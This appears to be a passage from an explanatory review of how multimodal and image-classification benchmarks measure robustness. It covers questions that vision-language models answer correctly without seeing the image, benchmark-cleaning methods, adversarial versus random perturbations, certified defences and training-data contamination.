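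Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was always larger than the accuracy that images added, but some of their own counts contradict this. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 (32.2%) correctly without images, compared with 68.8% with images. The images therefore added almost 37 points, and the mirage score is 47%. The counts come from a later experiment in the same study and may belong to a separate run. If so, the gap between runs is large enough to report.

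Asadi and colleagues also set GPT-5's reasoning effort to "high" with images but to "medium" without them, because "high" sometimes led to endless output. If the lower setting hurt accuracy, the true mirage score would be higher than the reported one, which would strengthen their conclusion. They found no significant difference between the settings on the datasets they checked. Running both conditions at "medium" would have avoided this uncertainty.

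### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often screen out questions that a model can guess without the image. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silent removal, in which the model isn't told that the image is missing. They added an instruction to GPT-5.1's prompt, telling it that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the instruction than with silent removal on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and tied in two. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times.

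They conclude that the model works in two distinct modes, and that answering as if it sees an image lets it use cues that it does not use when guessing. The drop in accuracy is convincing for this model, but the experiment does not establish this explanation. The added text told the model that the image was missing, told it to guess and asked for a written reason, and any of the three could have lowered accuracy. For example, a model told to guess might work less hard on the problem. Adding the three parts one at a time would separate their effects.

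A question that passes a guessing test may still be answerable from text alone, so designers should also screen with silent removal.

### A text-only model for chest X-rays

A dataset can contain cues that no ordinary model uses. To look for such cues, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The training data included the answers but not the images. On held-out questions, the model scored higher than every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

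The comparison with radiologists is less damning than it sounds, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the radiologists had no such practice. The model learned shortcuts based on regularities in how the questions and options were written and, like the retrained networks in ROAR, may have used cues that other models ignore. The result is still a strong reason not to treat a high ReXVQA score as proof of skill with X-rays, especially if the model's developer trained it on the public questions.

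### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to repair a benchmark, called B-Clean:

1. Run each model in the comparison on every question without images.
2. Delete any question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Run the models with images on the remaining questions.

An optional step, not used here, trains a text-only model and deletes the questions that model can answer. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after cleaning.

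| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Luck alone would delete many sound questions. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

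1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The chance is 58% with four options and 27% with ten. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, and the chance levels that Ahmed and colleagues calculated also imply about four options, but Saxena and colleagues used ten. The groups apparently used different versions under the same name, so their scores are not comparable.

The models did better than guessing, but on MicroVQA their correct answers were mostly on different questions. If a question's wording gave the answer away, several models should tend to get it right. The three sets of correct answers together covered 77% of MicroVQA, and sets of those sizes would cover 79% if they overlapped only by chance. Most of the deleted questions therefore probably had no obvious giveaway. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks.

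Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to 2,280 multiple-choice questions, using five newer or different models. It flagged 61.0% of them, fewer than the 69.9% expected from five independent guessers. The 17.5% it flagged among open-ended questions is much more informative, because a blind guess is rarely right on those.

A link between a model's answers with and without the image can explain the falls in accuracy. Deleting questions at random would not make the rest harder, so the falls cannot be due to luck. Suppose the wording favours the right answer on 45 of 100 questions and a wrong answer on the other 55, and every model follows the wording when it has no image. B-Clean deletes the 45, leaving only questions whose wording favours a wrong answer. A model that ignored the images would give the same wrong answers as before and score 0%, well below chance.

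GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on cleaned MicroVQA fits this pattern. The model answered 37 of 240 questions correctly, while guessing among five options would give 48 on average. Guessing would produce a score that low about 5% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Questions with a wrong answer in the official key also tend to remain after filtering, because a sensible guess never matches the key.

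Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned accuracies are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning. They emphasise that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes were between GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. These two models ended up about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, and gaps that small could easily be noise.

A less drastic filter would delete a question only if a model answered it correctly without the image in at least six of ten tries, with the options shuffled each time. A model guessing at random among five options would do this about 0.6% of the time. The filter would still delete some questions on which a model's fixed preference happened to match the correct answer. Keeping every question and reporting accuracy with and without images avoids this selection.

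### Repeats on other models

The exact rates in these studies are out of date because developers have since released newer models, but later work has found the same behaviour. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples and found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. They propose checking whether the image matches the question before releasing an answer. The best version of this check lowered the rate to 6.4%.

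Ahmed and colleagues repeated silent removal with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table gives average accuracies for five of their ten question sets.

| Questions | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% |
| Chest radiographs (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% |
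| Medical exams (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% |

These averages are of little use for judging GPT-5.5, which returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions asked without images. Ahmed and colleagues also limited most answers to 128 tokens. On MMMU-Pro, the average with images was 10%, far below chance, probably because the limit cut off answers before the models had chosen an option.

The images added 77 points on documents and almost nothing on the medical exams. In the study by Asadi and colleagues, which used different models that could reason at length, images added between 17 and 40 points on the same exams. A small gain may therefore mean that the models could not interpret useful evidence in the images.

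### Answerable without the image is not the same as answered without it

Suppose a model has to name the colour of a banana in a photograph. Without the photograph it still answers "yellow" and is usually right, so the question is a poor test of vision. This result doesn't show how the model reaches its answer when it has the photograph, because the text and the image may each be enough, like "great" and "superb" under the OR rule.

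A picture of a green banana would distinguish the two cases. If the model answers "green", it used the image, although it could have answered the original question without one. If it answers "yellow", it either ignored the image or gave more weight to what bananas usually look like. The tester should build such pairs from questions that the model answers correctly without the image, because removing the image doesn't show whether the model uses it for those questions. Images with the original answer but a different background would serve as a control.

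Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect from a model's internal activations whether it had used an image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model declined or expressed uncertainty when the image was missing. They left out ambiguous cases. To make the two classes comparable, they paraphrased each question four times and looked for versions of the same question that received different labels.

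The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers dropped a third, GLM-4.6-flash, because it declined too rarely to provide enough examples. On matched pairs from VQA-RAD, a linear classifier identified the label from one layer's activations with 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%. The activations therefore contain some information about the label that this word-based classifier did not recover.

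The weak point is the label, which counts a model as mirage-like even if it examines an X-ray and reaches the same answer it would have guessed without it. The classifier may also have learned to recognise questions that the model would decline to answer without an image, rather than cases where the model ignores an image it has been given.

Another classifier, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97% on VQA-RAD for Ovis. This result is partly circular because the label came from the response without the image, and the activations for that condition probably include the text of the same response, so a refusal would be easy to detect.

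Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes: a model may answer directly from patterns in the text, or it may internally form something like a false image and answer from that. They base this partly on how the question's wording changes the probability of the correct answer, compared with a bare "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average change in log-probability was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, meaning the wording made the correct answer less likely, so text patterns alone seem a poor explanation there. They present the two causes as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the activations and checking whether the answers change.

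### Sorting questions one at a time

An average Visual Gain can't show which questions need the image. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sort individual questions into four types: those answerable from the image alone, from the text alone, from either (which they call "redundant"), or only from both together ("synergistic"). The last two types correspond to the OR and AND rules. Their example of a redundant question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with Wyoming highlighted.

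The method runs many models on each question with both inputs, with only one and with neither. It then estimates the probability of a right answer in each condition for a model of average ability. If p_0 is the probability with neither input, p_v with the image, p_t with the text and p_vt with both, two of the four scores are

redundant = min(p_v, p_t) − p_0

synergistic = p_vt − max(p_v, p_t)

Suppose p_0 is 0.25, p_v is 0.80, p_t is 0.85 and p_vt is 0.90. The redundant score is 0.55 and the synergistic score is 0.05, so either input alone is nearly enough. If p_v were 0.30, p_t 0.35 and p_vt 0.85, the scores would be 0.05 and 0.50, and answering the question would require both inputs.

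These probabilities depend on which models the tester runs. If none of them can read a molecular diagram, the diagram will seem useless even for a question that requires it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimate, from the question itself, how the evidence is divided between image and text, and combine this estimate with the models' results.

In a test on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, the method chose the same type as human labelers for 61.3% of questions on average, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method, 41.5% for comparing raw accuracies and 25.0% for random choice. The human labels are uncertain too, because whether someone can answer from the text alone depends on what they know. Since the method's choices differ from the human labels on almost four in ten questions, it is better suited to finding questions for a person to check than to deleting them automatically.

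## What the scores say about attacks and real conditions

A tolerance score covers only the alterations that the tester tried. Developers usually want to know about others, such as those an attacker would look for or those that real cameras and users produce, but a good score doesn't show that the network will tolerate them.

### Random changes cancel, chosen changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a model can survive thousands of random alterations and still fail on a single chosen one. Suppose it adds up the values of 784 pixels, half with a weight of 1 and half with a weight of −1, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. A certain image scores 2.8. A tester moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, and most of the changes cancel out. The standard deviation of the change in score is

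0.01 × √784 = 0.28

Flipping the answer would take a change of ten standard deviations, which the random test will almost never produce. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel with a weight of 1 by 0.01 and raise the rest by the same amount. The score then falls by 0.01 × 784 = 7.84, which flips the answer, although no pixel has changed more than in the random test.

Deep networks aren't linear, but they behave almost linearly over small changes, and the gradient gives the attacker the direction to move each pixel.

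Running more random tests does very little to rule out a successful attack. If 3,000 random alterations leave an answer unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such alterations would change it. But there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose eight of 784 pixels. If one in a trillion were harmful, there would still be more than three million for an attacker to find. The worst result from a fixed list of alterations, such as the 133 settings in VLM-RobustBench, is not a true worst case either, because nobody searched for the alteration that would harm each model most.

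### Better on corruptions, worse under attack

Some training methods improve both kinds of robustness, but one kind can also improve at the expense of the other. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied how strongly individual units in a network respond to a single class. Their selectivity index for a unit is

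(m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)

where m_top is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

Researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity, and trained 20 copies of a small image network, ResNet-18, at each setting. Penalising selectivity raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. But under strong enough gradient-based attacks, low-selectivity networks did worse than high-selectivity ones. In turn, training on randomly altered images lowered selectivity, while training on attacked images raised it.

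To explain this, Leavitt and Morcos counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. In the early layers, networks with low selectivity used more directions. Attacks also changed the activations along more directions than corruptions did. They conclude that when many units respond consistently to changes in the input, an attacker has more ways to change the activations. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the trade-off, because they manipulated selectivity directly but only measured the number of directions.

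The experiments cover small convolutional networks with low accuracy on corrupted images, and Leavitt and Morcos hesitate to generalise from them. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) cites earlier findings that training against attacks can similarly harm performance on ordinary corruptions, so it also evaluates models not trained this way. A tester who cares about both attacks and ordinary corruptions has to measure performance on each.

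### A guarantee from random masking

Random masking can rule out a whole class of attacks if it is part of the classifier. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify an image of d pixels as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, each keeping k randomly chosen pixels and masking the rest.
2. Classify every copy with a network trained on such masked images.
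3. Return the class with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. A copy that keeps none of them is identical to the copy the clean image would have produced, so its vote can't change. Only copies that keep at least one changed pixel can vote differently, and their share is

D = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attack can therefore raise or lower any class's share of the vote by at most D. If the winning class starts with more than 0.5 + D, it still has more than half of the votes after the attack.

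Levine and Feizi tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With k = 45 and r = 8, about 62% of the copies contain none of the changed pixels, so D is about 0.38. If the winning class gets more than about 0.88 of the vote, the guarantee covers all 3.4 × 10¹⁸ choices of eight pixels, whatever values the attacker gives them.

The choice of k is a compromise. In the table, the median guarantee is the largest number of pixels that can be changed while at least half of the test images are still certain to keep the correct answer. The last column gives the most changed pixels that the formula could cover if every copy voted for the same class.

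| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median guarantee | Limit with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |

With 20 pixels, the network makes too many mistakes for most votes to be decisive. With 100, the votes are more accurate, but too many copies contain a changed pixel.

The method lowers accuracy on clean images, and the loss is larger for more complex pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 78.3% for a median guarantee of seven pixels. On ImageNet, it fell from 76.2% to 61.0% for a guarantee of 16 pixels out of 50,176, the area of a 4-by-4 square. Each prediction takes 10,000 runs of the network.

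Those 10,000 runs only estimate the vote share, so Levine and Feizi use a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence. If 8,800 of 10,000 copies vote for "7", the observed share is 0.88, but the lower bound is about 0.875. This bound is high enough to guarantee the answer against seven changed pixels but not eight. The 5% risk of error applies to each image separately, so a few certificates in a large test set may be wrong.

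The replacement value affects how accurate the votes are, but not whether the proof holds. The proof requires only that clean and attacked images are masked in the same way. Levine and Feizi gave missing pixels a code that no real colour uses. When they used the mean colour instead, accuracy on MNIST fell slightly, to 96.27%, and the median guarantee fell from eight pixels to seven.

They also attacked the MNIST classifier, and the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. A better attack might need fewer, but the guarantee means that, up to sampling error, no attack on the median image can succeed by changing eight pixels or fewer.

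The guarantee also covers only attacks that change a few pixels. A guarantee for eight pixels would not apply to the attack on the linear classifier, which changed all 784 pixels by a tiny amount, or to fog, which changes the whole picture.

### From simulated damage to new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions to see whether performance on artificially damaged images predicts performance in real conditions. One of the tests used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had helped collect to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. The standard models all scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original, even though its images are undamaged.

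Classifiers that are more accurate on the original test set also tend to do better on the new one. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy predicted from the original set

The prediction comes from a trend fitted to 78 models trained in the standard way. If standard models that score 76% on the original set usually score 64% on the new one, a model that scores 76% on the original and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2 points, because it scores 2 points above the prediction.

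Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to simulated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, enough to explain about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several sets of natural images, and it did not always work. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another, trained on 300 million images, showed no improvement.

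Effective robustness can also rise while a model becomes less accurate. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the plain difference in accuracy on the new set, which they call relative robustness.

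These results show that, for the models of 2020, an average score over many corruptions poorly predicted performance on new, undamaged photographs. Predicting performance on photographs taken in fog or with a shaking camera is a different matter, so the results don't contradict Hendrycks's finding that networks ranked similarly on simulated blur and real blurry photographs.

### Training on close relatives of the test

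Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggest that robustness carries over between similar kinds of damage. This could explain why studies of simulated and real damage disagree. It also means a developer can follow the rule against training on ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions and still gain an advantage by training on similar damage.

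In one experiment, networks were trained on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a picture, which looks a little like blur. These networks did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, although none of their training images contained motion blur. Training on colour changes did not help.

To measure how closely training alterations resemble a test corruption, they sampled 100,000 alterations and found the one whose effect on a network's internal features was closest to the corruption's average effect. Across 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, a smaller distance went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They used the closest alteration, not the average one, because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. When they mixed impulse noise into the training images, error on that noise stayed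 low until almost none of the images contained it.

Mintun and colleagues then created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that least resembled those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much several training methods reduced that error.

| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on new corruptions |
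|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, score almost the same on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Five other models that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent change between the two sets of corruptions, so the losses can't be explained just by the new set being harder.

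A network trained on one type of noise may fail on another that looks similar to people. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Mintun and colleagues recommend using some types of corruption during development and holding back dissimilar ones for the final test.

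### When the training data is the web

Developers often train recent models on huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar damage. They easily found close matches for its corruptions in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million web images.

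One benchmark uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small unrelated pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two image collections differ in a network's internal features, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and the new benchmark. The 58 models tested were generally less accurate on the new distortions than on ImageNet-C with the same 16 broad classes, and their accuracies varied more.

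To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, they trained one large vision transformer on the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours ("glitched") | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
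| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy on the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images fell slightly. A reader who saw only the 88% might conclude that the model handles strange images well in general. Li and colleagues think it probably learned cues that people would not use, and they ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

Without that training, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions, so progress since ImageNet-C can't all come from training on similar distortions. People still did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. The study's models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced them and may have been trained on LAION-C, because it is public.

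The differences in accuracy and distance don't prove that exposure explains the high ImageNet-C scores, since the new distortions may also destroy more information. A direct test requires training again without that exposure. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test for drawings, paintings and other artistic images. The researchers trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 57 million images selected in three ways. The table shows accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

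| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artistic images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artistic images | 39.0% | 40.8% |

More than half of CLIP's accuracy on artistic images therefore depended on having similar images in its training data. This is strong evidence about style, but the equivalent experiment for ImageNet-C would be harder. It would require removing blurred, noisy and compressed pictures from the training data, and many pictures are mildly damaged in these ways.

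Familiarity with the subject of a picture can also make a model look robust. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) tested how corrupting images changes models' estimates of people's ages. Vision-language models' estimates were unusually stable on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The paper attributes this to an identity shortcut, in which a model presumably recognises the celebrity and uses their identity to infer their age. The estimates would probably be less stable for unfamiliar people.

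### What a benchmark report has to state

Others can check a claim of robustness only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the test and judge how widely the result applies. The table uses an invented test of whether a model can read road signs through a dirty camera lens.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Alterations | Round brown spots in random places on 500 photographs, with ten random draws per photograph, and the code to reproduce them |
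| Severity | Spots covering 5%, 10% or 20% of the sign, and the share of signs that people can still read at each level |
| Replacement value | Colours taken from photographs through dirty lenses, with a second set of results for plain grey |
| Controls | A repeat of the clean run, spots of the same size beside the sign, and a run with the whole sign covered |
| Worst case | The lowest accuracy after a search for the most harmful spot positions, with the number of positions tried for each photograph |
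| Training exposure | Whether the developer trained on spots, grey rectangles or similar damage, and whether the test photographs were public before training |

The results should count answers that changed from right to wrong separately from those that changed from wrong to right. The worst-case entry has to include the search method, since a weak search finds few failures. If the search varied only the positions of spots, the result doesn't support a claim about other attacks.

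Training exposure is often the hardest detail to supply, because many developers don't publish their training data. The tester should then report it as unknown and also test the model on an uncommon type of damage, preferably using photographs taken after the model's release. If accuracy falls much further under this damage than under common damage that people find equally difficult, the model's familiarity with the common damage may explain part of its original score.
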